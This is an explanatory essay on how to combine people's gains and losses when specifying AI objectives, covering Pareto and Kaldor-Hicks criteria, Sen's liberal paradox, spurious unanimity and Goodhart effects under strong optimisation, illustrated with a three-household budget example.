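# Aggregating welfare when specifying AI objectives: Pareto, Kaldor-Hicks and distribution-sensitive criteria

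## What a rule for comparing gains and losses has to do

Welfare aggregation combines how well each of several people fares into a single ranking of outcomes. Economists have studied it as welfare economics since the late nineteenth century. Social choice theory, which also covers combining votes and preferences, goes back to Condorcet's work on elections in the 1780s. The problem now also arises in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. An AI system that sets prices, ranks applicants or drafts a budget leaves some people better off and others worse off, so whoever writes its objective decides, knowingly or not, how large one person's gain must be to outweigh another's loss.

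Suppose a government asks an AI system for advice on next year's budget. The country has three households, Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's, and the system must rank four options: no change (S) and policies P, Q and R. The table gives each household's yearly income under each option, in thousands of dollars.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (today) | 10 | 40 | 160 |
| P | 11 | 42 | 165 |
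| Q | 8 | 40 | 190 |
| R | 18 | 40 | 148 |

Telling the system to do what people want would not settle which option it should choose, because the three households want different things. If each wants as much income as it can get, Ana ranks the options R, P, S, Q, and Cleo ranks them Q, P, S, R. Ben likes P best and is indifferent among the other three, which all leave him at 40. Each household has a different favourite, so a vote on first choices ends in a three-way tie. Better information would not help, because the example already assumes the system knows exactly what all three want. Generosity would not reliably help either. If Cleo cared about Ana, she might stop supporting Q, but she would then have formed her own view of how Ana's loss of 2 weighs against Cleo's gain of 30, and Ben might form a different one.

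### Profiles, utilities and comparisons between people

Each row of the table is a welfare profile, a list of everyone's welfare levels in one outcome. Welfare means how well a person's life goes. The table uses income as a crude stand-in for welfare because income is easy to count, but 10 thousand dollars does less for Ana if she has four children or a chronic illness.

Economists represent preferences or welfare by numbers called utilities. An ordinal utility gives only the order of a person's outcomes. The numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent Ana's ranking of R, P, S and Q, and 1,000, 3, 2 and 1 represent it equally well. A cardinal utility also gives meaning to the relative sizes of the gaps between one person's outcomes. If income measures Ana's welfare cardinally, moving from S to R raises her welfare eight times as much as moving from S to P. The zero and unit of the scale are still arbitrary,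 as they are on a thermometer, so multiplying all of Ana's numbers by the same positive constant and adding any constant to all of them doesn't change the factor of eight.

Neither kind of utility shows how Ana's loss compares with Cleo's gain. That requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgment that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another person's loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* separates such "unit" comparisons (Cleo gains fifteen times what Ana loses in the move from S to Q) from comparisons of levels (Ana under R is still worse off than Ben under S). Cardinal utility is not enough for either, because each person's scale can be changed independently. Multiplying Ana's utilities by 100 and leaving Cleo's alone changes neither Ana's preferences nor the ratios between her own gains, but it raises her loss under Q from 2 to 200, far more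 than Cleo's gain of 30. Ana's choices among the four options can't reveal which scale is right. Measuring everyone's gains and losses in dollars provides a common scale, but it treats a thousand dollars as worth the same to a household on 10 thousand as to a household on 160 thousand.

A social welfare function is a formula that turns a welfare profile into one score, W(w₁, …, wₙ), where wᵢ is the welfare of person i. Outcome x ranks above outcome y when its profile has the higher score. Formulas differ in the comparisons they need. One that depends only on the lowest level in each profile needs comparisons of levels but not a common unit. A plain sum needs a common unit but not comparisons of levels, since adding a constant to one person's welfare number in every outcome changes no ranking. A formula that favours people at low levels, such as the sum of the square roots of everyone's welfare,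 needs both a common unit and a meaningful zero. The available information about welfare therefore limits the choice of formula before any ethical argument begins. With only preference orders and no comparisons between people, Arrow's theorem rules out every method that meets a short list of mild-looking conditions. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that richer information about welfare is the most promising way around this result.

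### Whose welfare, in what measure, combined how

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the design of an AI system that follows society's views into three decisions: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Baum is writing about people's ethical views, but aggregating welfare involves the same decisions about whose welfare counts, what to measure it in and how to combine the measurements.

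His running example is the autonomous vehicle. Fast driving suits the occupants, while slower driving saves energy, which benefits almost everyone else. He cites a study that found a 13% variation in energy efficiency per mile, depending on how engineers program the car. A car that learns its driving style from its occupants gives standing only to them. Even once standing is settled, the result can depend on how preferences are measured. If an environmentalist drives fast, a car that learns from her driving will also drive fast, while a car that asks her how she ought to drive will save energy, and there is a case for taking either result as her true view.

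Welfare is also hard to measure. If it is felt happiness, each person has access only to her own, so comparisons between people are hard to justify. If it is the satisfaction of desires, we can put everyone's best and worst outcomes at the same two points on a scale, but then a person content with cheap food counts as exactly as well off as a person satisfied only by caviar. Resources and the like are a less troublesome basis for comparison, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which is one reason worked examples so often use income. AI developers mostly collect preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises the further objection that the sum of people's elicited preferences may not track their welfare, but most applied methods for serving many people at once still aggregate preferences.

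A designer can make all three choices without noticing. Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that work on value alignment tends to rely on social aggregation "often implicitly or indirectly". Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) give an example from ordinary prediction in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*. A school has money to help some students pass an exam required for graduation. It trains a model on past students to predict which students the help will work for, and picks new students accordingly. Maximising the model's accuracy maximises the number of successes, but ignores who gets the help, how the benefits spread across students, and how much passing is worth to each of them.

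Rosenfeld and Xu write social welfare as an average over people, with each person's utility multiplied by a weight that a planner chooses. Accuracy fits that formula if the utility is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and everybody's weight is 1. Equal weights are a value judgment about distribution, like any other set of weights, even though they look like the absence of a decision. Something similar happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model on people's choices between its answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) argues that RLHF largely sidesteps the question of how to reconcile people who disagree.

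Baum thinks the designer cannot leave the whole matter to the AI system. A collective process can revise its own rules about membership, but it needs some members to start with. In the United States, for example, men voted on whether women could vote. Similarly, an AI system can ask people whom to consult, but its designers must choose the first people it asks.

The three-household example settles two of the choices by assuming that only Ana, Ben and Cleo count and that income is the measure. It leaves open how to combine their incomes into a ranking, which is where the criteria of welfare economics disagree.

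### Serving the operator and serving everyone affected

Gains and losses need to be combined across people only if more than one person has standing. Some definitions of AI alignment assume that only one person does, and others refer to "our" goals without saying who "we" are. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects other people. It has social alignment when it pursues goals consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. If Cleo owns the budget adviser and it recommends Q, it has perfect direct alignment, because direct alignment doesn't require it to consider Ana's loss.

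Direct and social alignment differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and whom the beneficiary does not compensate. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a developer called Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. He learns that it sharply increases political polarisation and does not change course. The model achieved the goal he gave it, so direct alignment held but social alignment failed. In another version, the polarisation dismays Mark. The same model with the same effects then counts as a failure of direct alignment, because the goal he wrote down was narrower than what he cared about. The public is equally polarised in both versions, but a test based only on the operator's wishes would flag only the second.

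Social alignment requires a system to internalise its externalities, which means counting the costs and benefits to others along with the operator's own. It does not require zero harm to others. Korinek and Balwit allow that a system which creates a great deal of value and displaces some jobs may well be worth having, provided society would choose that balance. Recording Ana's loss of 2 is easy, but it is harder to set the rate at which that loss offsets Cleo's gain of 30, and the concept of an externality does not provide one.

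A social welfare function would supply a rule for comparing gains and losses. Korinek and Balwit note that this appeals to AI developers, who already train systems to maximise a utility function. But they are wary of it, because a bad welfare function does social harm even if it is well intended, and because any such function presupposes a complete ranking of the options, which real societies do not have. They fall back on a partial ordering made up of the comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees.

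### Why strong optimisation makes the formula matter more

A finance minister also needs some way to trade Ana's income against Cleo's, but the choice of formula matters more for a powerful AI system because it can search far more options. Many budget changes are small or move all the households in roughly the same direction, and most formulas rank these the same way. The rankings differ for outcomes such as Q and R, in which one household gains a lot and another loses. An adviser who considers a handful of conventional proposals may find few such outcomes, while a system that searches many thousands of combinations of taxes, fees and benefits for the highest score will often end up at an extreme. If it found a way to make the trade in Q four times over, the profile would become (2, 40, 280). One formula may score this outcome even higher than Q because of Cleo's gain, and another even lower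 because Ana is close to destitute. The choice between them would then determine whether Ana loses four fifths of her income, rather than the one fifth she loses under Q.

Korinek and Balwit argue that a narrow goal becomes more dangerous as the capacity to optimise for it grows. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies this point to welfare scores, arguing that systems can optimise a small misspecification at scale and that a single aggregate can hide who loses and whether the losses are irreversible.

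Formal work on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people optimise for it, makes the argument more precise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers a true goal G and a measurable proxy M = G + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy between them. M and G can correlate well over the whole range of outcomes but negatively among the outcomes with the highest M. This happens when enormous discrepancies are common enough, for instance when ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of G. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that as the tail of ξ grows heavier, strong optimisation of M goes from useless for G to harmful.

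These results concern a goal and its proxy, so they bear on rival welfare functions only by analogy. In the analogy, M is the score under one formula, G is the score under another, and ξ is the discrepancy between them. The formulas' agreement on everyday policies is then poor evidence that they will agree on the policy a strong optimiser picks. However, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a benign case in which M and G stop correlating but G keeps rising as the system optimises M. Whether a given pair of formulas behaves this way depends on the available options, and a designer who has compared the formulas only on modest options does not know.

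The candidate rules fall into six families. Under Pareto criteria, a change is an improvement only if at least one person gains and nobody loses. Under compensation tests, the best known of which is Kaldor-Hicks, a change is an improvement if the gainers could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do. Plain totals and averages rank outcomes by the amount of something, such as income, and ignore who gets it. Sums of utility add up how much the income benefits each person, with or without weights, so they require comparing benefits between people. Inequality-averse welfare functions give a gain more weight the worse off its recipient is. Their limiting case is maximin, which ranks outcomes only by how well off the worst-off person is. Rules that limit individual loss maximise a total while capping how much any one person can lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues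 derive alignment procedures for this approach.

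## Pareto improvements: changes that leave nobody worse off

The Pareto criterion, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, covers only changes that make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Applying it therefore never requires weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

The criterion has a weak and a strong version, both stated in terms of wᵢ(x), person i's welfare in outcome x. The weak version ranks x above y if wᵢ(x) > wᵢ(y) for every person. The strong version ranks x above y if wᵢ(x) ≥ wᵢ(y) for every person and wᵢ(x) > wᵢ(y) for at least one. It also ranks x and y equal if everyone fares equally well in both. The strong version ranks every pair of outcomes that the weak one ranks, and some others. If Ana alone received an extra thousand dollars, giving (11, 40, 160), only the strong version would rank the result above S. When x ranks above y on the strong version,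 x Pareto dominates y, and the move from y to x is a Pareto improvement. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no feasible move from it is a Pareto improvement.

Hedden, in *Parity and Pareto*, points out that many well-known writers require a Pareto improvement to be "not worse" for each person when they should require it to be "at least as good". The two differ when a person cannot rank her options, as may happen with a career in music and a career in law. Suppose Ana finds x better than y but cannot rank z against either. Ben finds y better than z but cannot rank x, and Cleo finds z better than x but cannot rank y. Under the "not worse" definition, x ranks above y because it is better for Ana and not worse for Ben or Cleo. By the same reasoning, y ranks above z and z ranks above x, so the ranking is circular. Incomes can always be compared, so the problem doesn't arise in the budget example,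 but it could for a system that compares whole lives.

The four budget options form six pairs. The table shows which option gives each household more income.

| Pair | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Pareto ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and S | P | P | P | P above S |
| Q and S | S | equal | Q | none |
| R and S | R | equal | S | none |
| P and Q | P | P | Q | none |
| P and R | R | P | P | none |
| Q and R | R | equal | Q | none |

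The criterion ranks P above S but does not rank the other five pairs, which is different from ranking them as equal. If the adviser treated Q as equal to S because neither dominates the other, it would have to treat Q as equal to P for the same reason. P would then be equal to S, even though P dominates S.

P, Q and R are all Pareto optimal among the four options, and only S is not. Q is optimal even though it leaves Ana with 8 of the country's 238 thousand dollars, because every other option takes income away from Cleo. Giving Cleo everything would be optimal for the same reason. Nor does optimality make Q better than S. Moving from S to Q costs Ana 2, so it is not a Pareto improvement, although it leads from an outcome that is not optimal to one that is. A government that hears only that Q is "Pareto optimal" has learned that nobody can gain from here without somebody losing, and nothing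 about whether to go there. (Under some mathematical conditions, every optimal outcome maximises some weighted sum of utilities, so the label fits a very wide range of views about distribution.)

### Why economists adopted it

The criterion's main attraction is that it needs no interpersonal comparisons. The Mises Institute's *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* describes its revival. Earlier economists, including Edgeworth and Pigou, had argued that a dollar is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one, and that a progressive income tax therefore raises total utility. Lionel Robbins objected that this argument compares utility between people, and that such comparisons are ethical judgments. Economists who accepted his objection returned to Pareto's unanimity rule because it avoided the comparison. An AI adviser that knows only how each household ranks the options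 can still establish that P dominates S.

A Pareto improvement is also attractive because it seems to give nobody grounds for complaint, though this holds only if losing something is the only legitimate ground. P creates $8,000 of new income, of which Cleo gets $5,000 and Ana gets $1,000. Ana might accept P over S and still object that the adviser never offered her a more even split of the $8,000.

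Some economists would reply that the criterion was never meant to settle such complaints. *Equity and the Pareto Principle* reports that a peer reviewer doubted any economist treats the criterion as a reason to carry out a policy, since it concerns efficiency, not fair allocation. On that modest reading, it is a test for waste, and choosing S when P is available fails the test because it gives up income that everybody could have had. Problems arise when people use the criterion to decide which changes to allow.

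### The starting point and the veto

Dominance compares two profiles and needs no baseline, but a rule that permits only Pareto improvements needs one because it compares each option with the starting point. From S, the rule permits only a move to P. If the country had started at Q, it would stay there, since every other option would leave Cleo worse off by at least 25. It would also stay at R if it had started there. How the households reached their starting positions makes no difference. If Cleo had obtained part of her 190 by defrauding Ana, stopping the fraud would still not be a Pareto improvement.

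Whether a policy is a Pareto improvement also depends on whether the baseline is today or the future without the policy. Suppose that automation will cut Ana's income from 10 to 7 next year if the government does nothing, while Ben's and Cleo's incomes stay the same. Under Q, Ana will earn 8, which is 2 less than today but 1 more than if the government does nothing. Since Ben loses nothing and Cleo gains, Q is a Pareto improvement over doing nothing. An AI adviser that supplies the forecast would therefore also supply the baseline, and if its forecast for Ana were more pessimistic, more policies would count as harmless to her.

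A rule that permits only Pareto improvements gives every person a veto. If P cost Cleo ten dollars a year instead of paying her five thousand, it would no longer dominate S, whatever it did for Ana and Ben. The veto most benefits people who do well under the status quo, and anyone can abuse it by pretending to object until they are paid. The Pareto ranking alone creates no veto, because it leaves R and S unordered and so favours neither. S wins only if someone adds the principle that the system should do nothing when the criterion doesn't rank the options.

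Unanimity also becomes rare quickly as groups grow. If each of n people were equally likely to favour x or y, independently of the others, all of them would agree with probability 2^(1−n). That is one in four for three people, one in 512 for ten and about one in 500,000 for twenty. Real preferences are far from independent, so people agree more often than this, but almost any policy for a whole country will hurt somebody. Ordinary competition also hurts people. In Korinek and Balwit's example, two corporations have rival AI systems, and each improvement to one firm's system takes market share from the other. Social norms allow that loss so long as consumers benefit and the firms obey the law, but a strict Pareto rule would forbid it.

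### Preferences about other people's lives

So far each household has cared only about its own income. People also care about how they compare with others, and some goods, such as status, are positional, meaning that their value to one person depends on how much of them other people have. Under P, Cleo's income rises by $5,000, but her share of the country's income falls from 76.2% to 75.7%. If she values her share rather than her income, P makes her worse off, and the Pareto criterion can no longer rank the one pair it could rank before. If everyone cares only about their share, no Pareto improvement is possible, because shares always add up to 100% and one person's can rise only if another's falls.

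A designer could avoid this by counting only each household's own income. That would mean deciding that Cleo's wish to stay far ahead deserves no weight. This may be a good decision, but it requires a judgment about which preferences should count.

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that such preferences can bring the criterion into conflict with personal liberty. His theorem, often called the liberal paradox, shows that no method of ranking outcomes can satisfy three conditions at once. The first is that the method works whatever preferences people have. The second is the weak Pareto principle, which requires ranking x above y when everyone prefers x to y. The third is minimal liberty, which requires that at least two people each have some pair of outcomes, such as whether they themselves read a certain book, that is ranked by their own preference.

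Sen's example concerns a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes, and two people, a prude and a lewd man. In outcome a the prude reads it, in b the lewd man reads it, and in c nobody does. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have the lewd man exposed to it, so he ranks the outcomes c, a, b. The lewd man ranks them a, b, c, because he would enjoy the thought of the prude having to read it even more than reading it himself. Outcomes a and c differ only in whether the prude reads it, so liberty requires following his preference and ranking c above a. Outcomes b and c differ only in whether the lewd man reads it, so liberty requires following his preference and ranking b above c. Both men prefer a to b, so the Pareto principle requires ranking a above b. These rankings form a cycle, with c above a, a above b and b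 above c, so every outcome is worse than some other.

Hillinger and Lapham replied that liberalism protects a choice only when it does not affect other people's welfare. The prude minds what the lewd man reads, so on their view liberalism does not apply here. Sen (1971) pointed out that liberalism would then add nothing to the Pareto principle. Questions of liberty typically arise when someone wants to read a book or wear a dress and others, perhaps everyone else, think she should not. If liberalism stopped applying whenever anybody objected, it would not protect minorities or private life.

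Later work has made the conflict harder to avoid by changing definitions. Republican accounts of freedom, associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, are formally very close to Sen's condition, and *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that they lead to a version of the same inconsistency. Mapping Ignorance, a science website, reports that the philosopher Hun Chung showed that the conflict can persist even when people are allowed to describe and understand the same events differently.

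The paradox arises only when people have meddlesome preferences, and many decisions don't involve any. It matters for an AI system that takes everyone's stated preferences as input, because people will often have an opinion when asked about what others read, how they dress or what religion they follow. A system that acts on every unanimous preference will sometimes override a choice that would otherwise have been one person's right to make.

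### Agreement for opposite reasons

The reasons behind unanimity can also be a problem. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) begins by distinguishing preference from welfare. A smoker may prefer to keep smoking even though stopping would make his life better on the whole. Similarly, everybody may prefer x to y without all being better off in x, so a Pareto improvement in preferences need not be one in welfare.

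Mongin then describes a poor country, L, that could have a bridge to its fast-modernising neighbour, T, at no cost. One group in L dislikes the old way of life and believes that the bridge will end it by bringing in many people and products from T. The rest love the old way of life and believe that it will survive, because L is too small to interest T's businessmen and the bridge will only add a little convenience. So everyone wants the bridge. Mongin calls this agreement "spurious unanimity" and argues that it gives an outside funder no reason to build.

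Suppose the first group thinks the old way of life has a 0.9 probability of disappearing if the bridge is built, and values its disappearance at 1 and its survival at 0. The second group puts the probability at 0.1 and has the opposite values. To keep the case symmetrical, suppose also that each group would swap its probabilities of disappearance and survival if the bridge were not built. Each group then expects 0.9 with the bridge and 0.1 without it. Now suppose both groups come to agree on a single probability p that the old way of life disappears if the bridge is built. The first group then expects p with the bridge and 1 − p without it, while the second expects 1 − p with it and p without it. If p is above one half, the bridge is worse for the second group, and if p is below one half, it is worse for the first. No shared estimate makes the bridge better for both. An obituary, *Philippe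 Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

One natural repair is to defer to unanimous preferences only when people agree on both the probabilities and the values. Mongin finds a further difficulty with this. Suppose one in ten balls in an urn is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks both whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. A person who drew black thinks the other probably did too, making the total zero, so she answers "even". A person who drew white thinks the other probably drew black, making the total one, so she answers "odd". If both answer "odd", the observer can infer that both drew white, so the total is two and their unanimous judgment is wrong. Mongin proves that an observer who maximises expected utility and follows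 the repaired principle would have to adopt such judgments. In this example, the problem goes away if the two people hear each other's answers and revise their own.

Another repair, from a school of welfare economists whom Mongin calls *ex post*, applies the Pareto principle only to what people would want once the uncertainty was resolved. The decision-maker combines those preferences with her own probabilities. This resolves the bridge example, but it does not say where her probabilities should come from. Mongin adds that few consequences are final, since a bridge's effects have further uncertain effects.

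Mongin extends the charge to cases without any uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics welcome the first effect enough to put up with the second, while sentimentalists welcome the second enough to put up with the first. Mongin denies that their agreement should count here either. This seems much less persuasive, because nobody is mistaken, both groups will get exactly what they expected, and people with different values regularly make political bargains of this kind. His argument is strongest where people's reasons include factual beliefs that cannot all be true. An AI system that collects only rankings cannot detect those cases. It would have to ask people what they expect to happen, and perhaps let them compare their answers before it counts their votes.

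### Aligning AI with near-universal agreement

Korinek and Balwit fall back on a partial ordering that requires near-universal agreement rather than unanimity, so that a small minority cannot block a rule against discrimination or in favour of saving lives. The ordering may rank A above both B and C without ranking B against C. In practice, they count an AI system as socially aligned if its choices follow this ordering, and as violating social alignment if it makes a choice that society generally agrees it would not make.

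For some of the pairs that the ordering leaves open, people agree that the operator should be free to choose, as a firm is free to design its products. For others, people disagree and care about the result, and Korinek and Balwit look to governance to resolve the conflict and establish norms. Rights fit this scheme well because they settle a few comparisons and leave the rest open. Korinek and Balwit give the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, as examples. They also expect larger groups to agree on less, so a system that serves all of humanity would have fewer ranked pairs to follow than one that serves a club.

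The partial ordering is a weak requirement for an AI system, though training on pooled preferences can fail to meet even the basic Pareto requirement. The main difficulty is with "near-universal" agreement. Lowering the threshold from 100% to 99% removes the single objector's veto, and with it the guarantee that nobody loses. The dissenting 1% may be the people harmed. A policy that gave 99 people a dollar each and ruined the hundredth would pass if people voted in their own interests. Rights could block it, but only if society had already agreed on the relevant right.

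A threshold below 100% can also bring back circular rankings. Suppose 100 people rank 100 options. The first person ranks them in order from 1 to 100, the second ranks them from 2 to 100 and puts option 1 last, and each later person starts one option further along and wraps around in the same way. Then 99 people prefer option 1 to option 2, 99 prefer option 2 to option 3, and so on, until 99 prefer option 100 to option 1. With a 99% threshold, a circular ranking needs at least 100 options. A legislature rarely compares that many at once, but an optimiser that searches thousands of budgets does. Preferences are unlikely to form this exact pattern, though a dispute over who should bear a fixed cost comes close, because everyone wants somebody else to bear it.

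### Making the pie a thousand times larger

If people rarely agree when one person's gain is another's loss, one response is to look for futures in which almost everyone can gain. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk on long-term AI strategy, Eric Drexler (2018) argues that advanced AI could make such "Paretotopian" futures possible by enormously expanding productive capacity. He claims that when the total grows enough, parties that now compete over resources should care much less about the size of their shares.

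The argument assumes that utility is the logarithm of resources, so each doubling of resources adds the same utility. A and B each start with half of the total. The table shows their gains in utility when the total grows by half and when it grows a thousandfold. Each gain is the natural logarithm of the ratio of new to old holdings.

| Growth in total | A with 50% | A with 90% | B with the remaining 10% |
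|---|---|---|---|
| By half | ln 1.5 = 0.41 | ln 2.7 = 0.99 | ln 0.3 = −1.20 |
| 1000-fold | ln 1000 = 6.91 | ln 1800 = 7.50 | ln 200 = 5.30 |

If the total grows by half, taking 90% of it more than doubles A's gain and leaves B far worse off than at the start. If the total grows a thousandfold, taking 90% adds only about 8.5% to A's gain, and B still ends up with 200 times what it had.

The reward for greed is the same in both rows, ln 1.8 or about 0.59, but A puts more at risk by reaching for it when growth is larger. Suppose that a failed grab leads to a conflict that returns A to its starting point, for a gain of zero. With 50% growth, the attempt is worth making if its chance of failure is below about 59%. With thousandfold growth, that threshold drops to about 8%. Both thresholds are lower if conflict could leave A worse off than it is today. Drexler's conclusion therefore depends on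 the danger of conflict as well as on abundance. He recognises this, arguing that an attempt to take everything has negative value once the risk is counted.

An essay with the same title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, adds several qualifications. A person who receives $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling it than about receiving $200 million rather than $100 million, although logarithmic utility treats the two doublings as equal. This strengthens the argument, because the extra gain from getting 90% looks even smaller from people's current position. But it also means the argument depends on people making a single decision about the whole expansion. About seventeen rounds of 50% growth compound to a thousandfold increase, and parties that bargained again in each round would face the incentives in the table's first row every time.

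The essay concedes that the value people place on relative status can limit how far their goals align, and that the value they place on power over others "remains problematic". Growth does not create more power over others the way it creates more houses. In response, the essay asserts, but does not demonstrate, that one party's resources need not threaten another's security if defensive systems are good enough.

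Drexler measures improvement from the present distribution. In his talk, the billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the global poor stay at the bottom and have only orbital spacecraft. The Pareto criterion would accept a much smaller gain for the poor. After a thousandfold expansion, A and B each need 0.05% of the new total to keep what they had, so any split that gives each of them more than that makes both better off. In the budget example, Ana's income could rise from $10,000 to $11,000 while Cleo's rose to more than $200 million. Drexler wants "some reasonable division of gains", but the Pareto criterion does not supply that standard.

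In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) ask how the prospect of AI far beyond human ability should change policymakers' priorities, whatever their political views. Their efficiency goals concern the total benefit available, and they call an outcome inefficient if it is Pareto inferior to another possible one. They want progress that reaches the technology's full potential soon enough for people now alive to benefit, techniques that make AI behave as intended, drastic stabilising measures if global coordination would otherwise fail catastrophically, and an orderly transition. These goals can conflict in ways the Pareto criterion does not resolve, because no option is better for everyone. For example, someone old and ill may want fast progress because it offers the only chance of a cure, while a younger person gains more from a delay that makes the technology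 safer.

Their first allocation goal is continuity, meaning enough stability to keep wealth and power from becoming needlessly concentrated or changing hands at random. They also want "epsilon-magnanimity", meaning that when a tiny fraction of resources would satisfy a widely acceptable value, such as a decent income for everyone, somebody should spend it. For example, 5% of world output could pay every person $40,000 a year if the economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. For an extremely rich state, they argue, the difference between giving nothing and giving 0.1% may matter more than the difference between 1% and 10%. Epsilon-magnanimity guarantees Ana a minimum, which the Pareto criterion does not, but it leaves almost all of the surplus undivided.

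The argument for the remaining allocation goal, universal benefit, is about risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share in the danger of building a superintelligence. If the project succeeds and she receives nothing, she will still have been worse off while the risk lasted, because she faced a chance of death with nothing to gain. A comparison of incomes before and after would leave out this harm and show a Pareto improvement, since her income is unchanged. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that everyone exposed to the risk should get a share of the benefits. They also warn against applying the principle so strictly that it stifles useful experiments. Charging innovators for the risks they impose without crediting them for the benefits they spread could produce worse incentives than ignoring both. Under this principle the girl must actually be paid, whereas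 the Kaldor-Hicks test requires only that the winners could afford to pay her.

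## Kaldor-Hicks: gains large enough to compensate the losers

A rule that permits only Pareto improvements would have blocked many reforms that economists have long recommended. In 1938 Roy Harrod gave the example of the Corn Laws, the British restrictions on grain imports that Parliament repealed in 1846. Repeal helped people who bought bread and hurt people who owned farmland. Harrod argued that if nobody can compare one person's utility with another's, economists cannot recommend even repeal, and the economist who gives advice is "completely stultified". *The Paretian System*, on the HET Website, reproduces the passage. Nicholas Kaldor replied in a short note in 1939, which the encyclopedia entry *Welfare Economics* treats as the start of the "New Welfare Economics".

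Kaldor replied that an economist can recommend a reform without comparing utilities. The economist need only show that the rest of the community would still be better off than before if everyone who lost from the reform were fully compensated. Kaldor thought that whether the landowners should actually receive anything was a political question. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, notes that economists therefore also call this a test for potential Pareto improvements.

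### Two tests that differ in whose goods are re-divided

Two outcomes, x and y, each have their own stock of goods divided among the people. Redividing the goods within each outcome would produce a different set of welfare profiles.

- **Kaldor's test.** The move from x to y passes if some re-division of the goods in y Pareto dominates x.
- **Hicks's test.** The move from x to y passes if no re-division of the goods in x Pareto dominates y.

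A change passes Kaldor's test if the gainers could pay the losers to accept it and still be better off. It passes Hicks's test if the losers could not profitably pay the gainers to give it up. Lozada (2021) shows in a rough draft on cost-benefit analysis that a change from x to y passes Hicks's test exactly when the change back from y to x fails Kaldor's test.

The tests' names can be confusing because Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, stated Kaldor's version. He called a reform a "permitted reorganisation" if it would allow for compensation and still show a net advantage. Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, trace the separate Hicks test to a paper he published in 1940.

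The table shows how each option in the budget example changes the three households' incomes from today's level, in thousands of dollars.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +1 | +2 | +5 | +8 |
| Q | −2 | 0 | +30 | +28 |
| R | +8 | 0 | −12 | −4 |

Q passes Kaldor's test because Cleo could cover Ana's loss of 2 out of her gain of 30. If Cleo pays Ana 3, the profile becomes (11, 40, 187), which is a Pareto improvement on S. If she pays nothing, Q still passes, and Ana lives on 8 instead of 10. Q also passes Hicks's test, because Ana would offer at most 2 to stop Q and Cleo would want at least 30 to give it up.

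R fails both tests. If Ana gave Cleo her whole gain of 8, Cleo would still be 4 worse off than in S. Cleo could also give Ana 8 to stay at S, and the result, (18, 40, 152), would be as good as R for Ana and Ben and better for Cleo.

When income is the only good, as it is here, either test ranks outcomes by total income, which is how advocates of "wealth maximisation" rank legal rules. The order is Q (238), P (218), S (210), R (206). This is also Cleo's order of preference.

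The two tests give different results only when total gains equal total losses. Suppose the government moves 5 from Cleo to Ana at no cost. The transfer fails Kaldor's test, because after compensation nobody would be ahead, but it passes Hicks's test. The same is true of a transfer of 5 from Ana to Cleo, so neither test distinguishes a costless transfer to the poor from a costless transfer to the rich. Any transfer that wastes something fails both tests. R fails them because Cleo gives up 12 and Ana receives only 8. Repealing R would pass both, although it would take 8 from the poorest household to give 12 to the richest.

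### Measuring gains and losses in money

To apply Kaldor's test in practice, economists need a sum of money for each person. The usual one is the compensating variation (CV), the amount that, taken from or given to a person after a change, would return her to her earlier level of welfare. Let v(p, m) be the highest utility a person can reach at prices p with income m. If a change takes her from (p, m) to (p′, m′), her CV satisfies

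v(p′, m′ − CV) = v(p, m).

A gainer's CV is the most she would pay for the change, and a loser's is the least she would accept as compensation, counted as a negative number. The practical version of Kaldor's test is to add up everyone's CVs, and the change passes if the sum is positive. Prices don't change in the budget example, so each household's CV equals its change in income.

A related measure, the equivalent variation (EV), is the sum that would have raised or lowered the person's welfare by the same amount if the change had never happened: v(p, m + EV) = v(p′, m′). Economists use it for Hicks's test. For a gainer, it is the least she would accept to go without the change.

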